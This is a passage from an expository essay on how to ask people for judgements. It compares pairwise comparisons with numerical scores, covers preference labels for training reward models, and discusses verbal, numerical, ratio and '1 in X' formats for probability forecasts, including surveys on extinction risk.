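| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, numbers converted | 1,000 comparisons are worth | Error per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 1,410 scores | 0.27σ |
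| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 730 scores | 0.37σ |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 550 scores | 0.43σ |

People compared circles very accurately, but the result for circles reflects that most of those comparisons were too easy to show how far apart the circles were. If the designer used rough scores to pick pairs of nearly equal circles, 1,000 comparisons could be worth up to about 1,800 scores. She has more reason to use comparisons if she needs only the order of the items, as Shah and his colleagues' tests showed.

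Comparisons can also take longer than scores. At the speeds of Hui and Berberich's workers, who judged web pages, people could give about 1,420 scores in the time it takes to make 1,000 comparisons, which would eliminate the advantage of comparisons for piano notes. However, the table leaves out differences in how generously people score, which comparisons avoid.

The designer can also combine comparisons and scores. She would learn about as much about the distances between the piano notes from 900 comparisons and 100 scores as from 1,370 scores. The 100 scores would also let her estimate the notes' average level to within about 0.1σ, which she couldn't do from comparisons alone. A small share of scores is therefore enough to put a ranking on a meaningful scale, unless the people who give the scores all err in the same direction.

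### Preferences between two replies

Language model developers collect comparisons on a large scale. An annotator sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any reply a single number. They then train the language model to write replies that get high numbers.

The reward model usually uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, treating rewards as the qualities and setting the noise scale to 1. Its penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, P is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises its reward relative to the other reply's much more strongly. But annotators' choices don't always reflect quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators may favour a confident answer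 even when it is wrong.

If several annotators compared the same two replies, the split of their votes would show how far apart the replies are, but developers often collect only one vote per pair. That vote is the same whether the annotator finds the preferred reply slightly better or far better.

Grades such as "slightly better" could supply what is missing, for example by serving as soft labels. If the designer treats "slightly better" as a 75 percent preference, the average penalty is lowest when the rewards differ by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. A tie becomes 50 percent and pulls the rewards together. "Much better" might become 95 percent, a difference of about 2.9. These percentages are right only if other annotators agree with the choice that often, so the designer should measure agreement instead of guessing.

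Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid choosing percentages by using only the order of the grades. If one annotator calls one preference clear and another slight, their method trains the reward model to give the clear one a larger difference. It doesn't compare grades from different annotators, who may mean different things by "slight". For example, suppose the model gives the clear preference a difference of 2 and the slight one 0.5. The method multiplies two probabilities, that the clear preference comes first and that the slight one then beats a fixed value of zero:

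e² / (e² + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.46

If the two differences were swapped, the result would be 0.14. Training raises this probability, which moves the model towards the order the annotator gave.

They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies and marked each preference as slight or clear. Four workers judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models 30 times with each method and measured their accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

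| Measure of how strong a preference is | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The annotator's own grade, slight or clear | 0.6 points (not statistically significant) |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points |

Annotators' response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in grades, categories and reasons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the grades helped so little because people report the strength of their preferences inconsistently, and because too few annotators gave a useful mixture of slight and clear answers. The result fits Xu and colleagues' advice to be wary of reported strengths, but it doesn't show that grades are worthless. The method also discards ties, which could have shown where differences were small.

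When it used agreement between annotators, the method matched ordinary training with about 30 percent fewer pairs. This is useful to a developer who already pays four people to judge each pair, since she only has to keep the split of votes. It's a poor reason to start paying four, because the same money could buy one judgement on each of four different pairs, and the experiment didn't test that alternative.

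### Running a pilot

Since the best format depends on the task, a designer should first try the candidate formats on a small sample of items. She should randomly assign each annotator to one format, because people who use more than one may convert their answer from one format into another. The sample should include some items with known answers, and some that appear twice, far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer.

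The designer can estimate noise directly from repeated scores. She squares the difference between each pair of scores for the same item, averages the squares, halves the result and takes the square root. With 100 repeated items, this estimate is typically within about 7 percent of the true value. She should calculate it separately for repeats by the same person and for scores from different people. If scores vary far more between people than within one person's repeats, she can try adjusting for how generous each person is before giving up on scores.

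For comparisons she can count how often people repeat their choice. If they do so with frequency c, and their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, the error rate is

e = ( 1 − √(2c − 1) ) / 2

so people who repeat 68 percent of their choices are wrong about 20 percent of the time. This misses any mistake that people make consistently, which is why she also needs items with known answers. She can find the error rate for numbers by converting them into comparisons of the same pairs, and then use both rates to work out how many scores a comparison is worth. If it is worth 1.4 scores and takes less than 1.4 times as long, she should compare.

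A small pilot can detect only large differences. With 200 comparisons, an error rate of 20 percent has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. For the piano notes, that uncertainty alone would mean one comparison could be worth anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7 scores.

If a researcher wants to measure annotators' doubt, she can give one group a percentage scale and another a few levels, then calculate Brier scores on the items with known answers. To compare the groups fairly, she should use half of those items to learn how often answers at each level or in each range of percentages are right, and calculate the scores on the other half. For preferences, she can check whether a second annotator agrees more often with choices that the first called "much better" than with those called "slightly better". If not, she can drop the grades and spend the time on more pairs. If numbers and levels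 do about equally well and take about as long, she should collect numbers, because she can sort them into levels later.

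## How should forecasters be asked for probabilities?

Forecasters judge events that nobody can check yet, and other people often act on their answers. Many institutions have them answer in words. US intelligence agencies, for example, give their analysts seven levels, each with an official range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
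| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | above 95% |

The table defines each term for analysts, but a reader who hasn't seen it will interpret the terms in her own way. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites an earlier finding that people took "likely" to mean anything from 30 to 80 percent. The agencies' range for "unlikely" includes 30 percent.

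People agree more about what probability a forecast implies when they can read the whole document. Lehner and colleagues gave readers 14 published political forecasts and asked what probability each document implied for the events in it, regardless of the readers' own views. Three readers gave probabilities for the same 201 events, and their answers correlated at 0.70. Still, one reader's answers averaged 71 percent and another's 62 percent. When asked how likely Turkey was to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in Iraq, according to a US intelligence report, the three readers answered 70, 30 and 50 percent.

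Lehner and colleagues could score forecasts that contained no numbers by averaging such readings. This works well for old documents, but for new ones it is easier to ask the forecaster for a number. Lehner and colleagues also expect forecasters to misremember what they meant, so that "a fair chance" will seem to have meant a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't.

Printing the numerical range right after each probability phrase helps readers interpret the phrase as intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the US scale on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32 percent of the time without the ranges, and 66 percent of the time with the range in brackets after each phrase. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers hovered over a phrase, made little difference.

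In experiments published in 1996, the psychologists Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells found that verbal estimates of likelihood often predicted people's preferences and intentions better than numerical ones did. They suggested that asking for a number makes people reason by rules, while asking for words leaves more room for the intuitions behind many choices. If Ana has read that 10 percent of ferries leave late, she will probably say "10 percent" when asked for the numerical chance that hers will. If she says "quite likely" when asked for words, that may be a better clue to whether she will take the ferry, though it is less useful for judging whether the ferry will be late.

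### What numbers do to decision-makers

Many of the forecasters Lehner and colleagues mention prefer words because they think numbers mislead readers by suggesting false precision. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical assessments were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. We would expect the opposite if numbers had given them a false sense of certainty.

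Research on weather forecasts also favours numbers. According to the review *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), calibrated probabilities improved people's decisions and increased their trust in the forecast. Matching the probability to the decision mattered more than whether it was given as a percentage or a frequency. For example, people deciding whether to warn of winds above 20 knots made few errors when they knew the probability of such winds. Someone deciding whether to book a ferry should therefore ask Ana for the chance that the bridge will be shut, rather than the chance that it will be open.

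But Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser also found that the professionals became more overconfident when they gave their own probability estimates as numbers, and that the effect was strongest among those who estimated badly. This is a better argument for coarse questions than the evidence on the limits of perception, because it concerns probability estimates by people who make them for a living. Friedman and his colleagues think training may correct the problem. If a forecaster is untrained and has no earlier answers that could be used to correct her overconfidence, seven levels with printed ranges may be safer, since rounding to seven levels makes ordinary forecasters only slightly less accurate.

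### Finding a number from order alone

An asker can also find Ana's probability without having her state one. He offers her a prize if the bridge reopens, or the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn, and she picks the bet she prefers. Half of the balls are red at first. If she prefers the bridge, her belief is above 50 percent, so he next offers an urn with 75 percent red balls. Each choice halves the interval that contains her belief. If she believes 63 percent and never makes a mistake, the questions go like this:

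| Red balls in the urn | Ana prefers | Her belief lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the bridge | 50 and 100% |
| 75% | the urn | 50 and 75% |
| 62.5% | the bridge | 62.5 and 75% |
| 68.75% | the urn | 62.5 and 68.75% |
| 65.63% | the urn | 62.5 and 65.63% |
| 64.06% | the urn | 62.5 and 64.06% |
| 63.28% | the urn | 62.5 and 63.28% |

After seven choices the interval is about 0.8 points wide (100/128). But if she picks the wrong bet in the first question, the asker looks for her belief between 0 and 50 percent. She then correctly prefers the bridge six times in a row, and he concludes that her belief is between 49.2 and 50 percent. That interval looks very precise, but it is 13 points too low.

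She would have been much more likely to make a mistake in the third question, because 62.5 is so close to 63, but it would have put her result off by only about a point. In general, a single wrong choice moves the result to just the other side of the urn's percentage in that question, so the mistakes people are most likely to make distort the result least.

Mistakes still add up. If her belief varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, her first choice is wrong about 10 percent of the time, and the final result is typically off by 7 or 8 points. Averaging seven numerical answers with the same noise would leave an error of less than 4 points, so this method is worthwhile only if comparisons are much less noisy than numbers. The asker can improve it by repeating the early questions. If he asks the first one three times and takes the majority answer, the chance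 of an error falls from 10 to about 3 percent, provided her mistakes are independent. He should also be suspicious when every later answer points in the same direction.

Urns can introduce a bias, because many people would rather bet on known odds than on an uncertain event. Someone with this preference might switch to the urn at 58 percent when she can bet on the bridge reopening, and at 32 percent when she can bet on it staying shut. Her two probabilities would add up to only 90 percent. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events* (Baillon, 2008) tested a method that avoids urns. The asker looks for two events that Ana is equally willing to bet on. If exactly one of them must happen, each has a probability of one half. For example, she might be as willing to bet that the bridge reopens by Thursday noon as that it reopens later. The asker can then divide the time before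 Thursday noon into two equally likely periods, each with a probability of one quarter. Since all the bets are about the bridge, a dislike of unknown odds affects them equally.

Both methods take time, which becomes a problem when someone needs many probabilities. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, needed about a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists for a model of tumours of the oesophagus. With seven choices for each probability, that would have meant about 7,000 questions. They tried lotteries but gave up because the method was far too slow and the specialists found it hard to imagine the bets, which involved rare or unethical situations.

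### Checking comparisons for coherence

Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe the traditional case for asking people which of two events is more likely instead of asking for numbers. Theorists have argued that people can make these comparisons directly but can't judge numerical probabilities directly, and comparisons also appear to be more stable over time. But a set of comparisons is much harder to check for *coherence*, meaning that some assignment of probabilities agrees with all of them.

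Suppose exactly one of n outcomes will happen. An event can be any combination of outcomes, such as "Monday or Wednesday", so there are 2ⁿ events to compare. Many comparisons are unnecessary. "Monday or Wednesday" can't be less likely than "Monday", and to compare "Monday or Wednesday" with "Monday or Friday" we only have to compare Wednesday with Friday. Even without these, the number grows quickly:

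| Outcomes | Events | Pairs of events | Pairs left after removing the unnecessary ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 90 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 28,501 |

A forecaster needs to give only nine probabilities for ten outcomes, because the tenth is whatever remains of 100 percent. Those nine numbers determine all 523,776 comparisons between sets of outcomes, and they are coherent if none is negative and their total is at most 100 percent.

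Comparisons can be incoherent in ways that are difficult to notice. Suppose Ana makes four judgements about five outcomes:

- D is less likely than "A or C".
- "B or C" is less likely than "A or D".
- "A or E" is less likely than "C or D".
- "A, C or D" is less likely than "B or E".

Any three of these can be true together, but all four can't. The less likely sides add up to A, C and D twice each and B and E once each. The more likely sides add up to the same total, so that total would have to be smaller than itself.

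Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of axioms captures all the rules for coherent comparisons of probability. If people can also add probabilities, a short and intuitive list is enough, and checking for coherence becomes no harder in the worst case. Checking conditional comparisons, such as whether rain is more likely given wind than snow is given frost, falls in a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder. Numbers are simpler than comparisons in this respect, although they require more from the person who gives them.

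### How many times as likely?

An asker can learn more from each pair by also asking how much more likely one event is than the other. Por and Budescu (2017) turn such answers into probabilities in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*. Suppose the bridge will reopen this week, next week or later. Ana says this week is twice as likely as next week and 4 times as likely as later, and that next week is 3 times as likely as later. Her answers don't quite fit together, because the first and third imply that this week is 2 × 3 = 6 times as likely as later, but she said 4.

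The method puts all the ratios in a table and takes the *geometric mean* of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means gives the probabilities:

| | Compared with this week | Compared with next week | Compared with later | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This week | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Next week | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
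| Later | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The final probabilities make this week 1.75 times as likely as next week and 4.6 times as likely as later, and next week 2.6 times as likely as later. Each of her ratios has changed by the same factor, about 1.14, so the inconsistency is spread evenly over her answers.

Por and Budescu tested the method in two studies. In one, people judged combinations of real events, such as a sunny day and a rise in the stock market. In the other, they first learned how often made-up pairs of events occurred. In both studies, probabilities derived from ratios were significantly more accurate than direct estimates. *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events* (Por, 2013) found that less numerate people were more accurate with the pairwise approach. More people chose to review their answers when they gave direct estimates,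 but reviewing didn't make them more accurate.

These results support giving people something to compare with. They don't show that coarse answers are better, because "3 times as likely" is a number on a scale with no upper limit. The method also requires more questions, since four outcomes have six pairs, and it forces the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. Direct estimates often don't, and correcting them might narrow the gap.

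*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) examined this kind of correction with both methods and found that it always improved accuracy. There is a mathematical reason for this. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, 20 percent that it was Buzz Aldrin, and 70 percent that it was one of the two. The last number should be 80, the sum of the first two. The smallest correction that makes the answers coherent, measured by squared distance, moves each by 3.3 points, to 56.7, 16.7 and 73.3. The total of the three Brier scores then falls by 0.0033, no matter who was first.

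Fan and colleagues also found that people were about as overconfident when they gave ratios as when they gave direct estimates. So asking for ratios doesn't solve the overconfidence that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found with numbers.

A single yes-or-no event has only one ratio, the odds. If Ana says that the bridge is 1.7 times as likely to reopen as to stay shut, her probability is 1.7 / 2.7, or 63 percent, and there is no other ratio to check it against. Asking for ratios is more useful for quantities, such as the number of days until the bridge reopens. People's direct estimates of these depend on how the asker divides the range. For example, people tend to give "next week" a higher total probability when it is split into five separate days. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions* (Fan, 2019) found that ratio judgements were more accurate than direct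 estimates and less sensitive to these divisions.

### Very unlikely events

Whole percentages are too coarse for risks well below 1 percent, but finer numbers are hard to judge. In slides on expert judgement, the engineer van Dorp says people have no natural feel for probabilities near one in a million unless they have seen a great many cases. He recommends paired comparisons instead.

One solution is to have people complete the phrase "1 in X", which also prevents them from answering zero. Another is a logarithmic scale. *The Improbability Scale* defines a number for each event as

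IS = −log₁₀(p)

so that each extra point makes the event ten times less likely. Reference events help people find their place on it:

| Event | IS | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a 7 with two dice | 0.8 | 1 in 6 |
| Major failure on a Space Shuttle launch, from experience | 2.3 | 1 in 200 |
| Being struck by lightning in a given year | 5.4 | 1 in 250,000 |
| A royal flush in the next five cards | 5.8 | 1 in 650,000 |
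| Winning the Powerball jackpot | 8.1 | 1 in 130 million |

The logarithmic scale also makes bisection work for small risks. If an engineer thinks a bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing, seven choices between urns on the ordinary scale show only that her belief is below 0.8 percent. If the asker instead repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 10 on the logarithmic scale, starting with a lottery that wins 1 time in 100,000, seven correct choices determine her probability to within a factor of 1.2. However, she may not be able to tell a 1 in 10,000 lottery from a 1 in 12,000 lottery.

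The most striking evidence about formats for small risks comes from a survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts discussed and forecast threats to humanity in the tournament. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. In a follow-up with the same sample, it gave people ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

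| Median answer | In percent | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first answer fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Rounding can't explain this, because someone who believed 1 in 15 million and had to use whole percentages would answer 0, or at most 1, not 5. Most people probably had no settled probability and were influenced by the format of the question. People usually hear percentages used for things with a fair chance of happening, such as rain or election results, and "1 in a million" used for unlikely things, such as winning the lottery.

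The follow-up changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which mattered more. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects by asking for either percentages or odds, each with or without examples. Examples that are mostly fairly likely, such as a die landing on 5, would also be worth trying. Until then, neither median is a reliable measure of what the public believes.

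Other surveys that ask for percentages have the same weakness. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans in which the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, while the median was about 15 percent. Some people who answered 1 percent may have meant "practically no chance".

The follow-up covered only the public. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, and many of the experts had already thought about these risks, so the format probably affects both groups less. But even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller than on the public, it would still change their answers by a factor of several hundred. Superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38 percent, so at least some of them were willing to use fractions of a percent. Others answered exactly zero, and superforecasters gave 25 of the 31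 zeros across four extinction questions in the tournament. With an odds format, they would have had to say how small a chance they meant.

We can't settle which format is more accurate for such risks by waiting to see what happens. The institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, but this is little evidence of how accurate they are at probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or less. To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, we would have to observe about 3,000 independent cases in which the event never happened. Discussion doesn't settle the question either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate in the tournament hardly changed either side's views.

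The 2023 post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts as one of five topics for the institute's next research. A natural test would ask forecasters about rare events, such as uncommon accidents or diseases, whose frequencies are known but not to them, and compare how far their answers are from the truth on a logarithmic scale.

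The probabilities given for reference events also need checking. The lifetime risk of death from lightning in the survey (1 in 300,000) and the yearly risk of being struck on the Improbability Scale (1 in 250,000) can't easily both be right. The yearly figure implies a 1 in 3,100 chance of being struck over 80 years, so only about 1 in 100 people struck would die, while the usual estimate is about 1 in 10. Cards and coins are safer examples because anyone can calculate their probabilities, such as the chance of about 1 in a million of getting twenty heads in a row.

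Small probabilities are also difficult to combine. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The average of those two extremes is 5 percent, practically what it would be if the more optimistic expert had said zero. Their geometric mean is 1 in a million. The choice of average can matter as much as the format, and whoever asks the question should make that choice before seeing the answers.

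### Novices, experts and crowds

Novices need the most help with the scale. Ratio questions suit them when there are three or more possible outcomes, because Por found that less numerate people benefited from these questions. For a single event, a visible scale with words and numbers side by side is quicker. It should also include a "don't know" option, so that people don't answer 50 percent to mean that they don't know.

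Van der Gaag and colleagues developed a scale of this kind for their cancer specialists, who had little experience of putting their knowledge into numbers. They had first tried a horizontal line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, with questions written in mathematical notation, but the specialists found that the line gave them too little guidance. Because they marked several probabilities on the same line, they also tended to space the marks to look attractive. Asking them to imagine how many of 100 similar patients would have a certain feature didn't work either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they couldn't picture 100 such patients.

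The researchers then wrote each question in plain language and printed it beside its own vertical scale, which had both numbers and seven verbal labels. They spaced the labels according to how far apart other people judged the words to be, with "probable" at about 85 percent, "expected" at about 75 and "improbable" at about 15. The specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour this way and found it much easier than any method they had used before. They thought more in words when they were less sure of a probability, and the labels helped them find a position on the scale.

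The specialists still misunderstood one word. They took "improbable" to mean 5 percent or less, because cancer doctors rarely call anything "impossible" in front of patients and say "improbable" instead. Anyone who borrows such a scale for another profession should therefore check how that profession uses the words.

Experienced forecasters with good records can give a number, in whole percentages or finer, and switch to odds for risks below 1 percent. For a quantity such as a date or a price, the asker can either give them ranges and ask for the probability of each, or give them probabilities and ask for the values. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares these two formats. With the second, Ana might say she is 10 percent sure the bridge will open by Tuesday, 50 percent sure by Thursday and 90 percent sure by the following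 Wednesday. The asker then doesn't have to choose ranges that could influence Ana's answer.

When many people are forecasting, the asker can get two or more logically related numerical probabilities from each person, measure how close each set is to being coherent, and give more weight to the people who are closer. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports that this improved accuracy by up to 30 percent over a simple average. In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a separate questionnaire to measure coherence, based on evidence that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate.

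Collins, Mandel and colleagues caution in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that coherence on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on a different one, and that coherence weights work less well when the format makes coherence trivial. If people see both questions together, for example, anyone can make the probabilities of "reopens" and "stays shut" add up to 100. The asker should therefore separate related questions. A scale of five boxes would hide much of the incoherence, since someone who would say 63 and 45 and someone who would say 63 and 55 might tick the same two boxes.

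### Starting with a coarse question

A coarse question can also be a first step towards a numerical one. Van der Gaag and colleagues planned to find out which probabilities most affected the model's results and refine only those, so they told the specialists that rough answers would do at first.

Suppose Ana will cancel a trip if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the bridge is shut and the ferry isn't running. She puts the chance that the bridge is shut between 20 and 40 percent. If the ferry has a 1 to 5 percent chance of not running, and the two are independent, the combined risk is at most 2 percent and she doesn't need more exact estimates. If the ferry's chance is also between 20 and 40 percent, the combined risk could be from 4 to 16 percent, so it is worth asking for more exact estimates of both.

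For small risks, the asker can start by finding the rough order of magnitude. They might offer "more than 1 in 100", "1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000" and "less than 1 in 10,000", then ask for a percentage if the forecaster picks the first range and for "1 in X" otherwise. Forecasters then don't have to use odds for an event they think is fairly likely, or write 0.0001 percent for one they think is extremely unlikely.

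The first question may influence answers to the second, as the examples may have done in the survey about extinction. People may assume that the middle option is a normal answer, or stick to a range they chose carelessly. The asker can let people change their range, and can give different people different boundaries. If those who saw a boundary at 1 in 10,000 give much higher probabilities than those who saw one at 1 in a million, their numbers depend more on the form than on their beliefs about the event.
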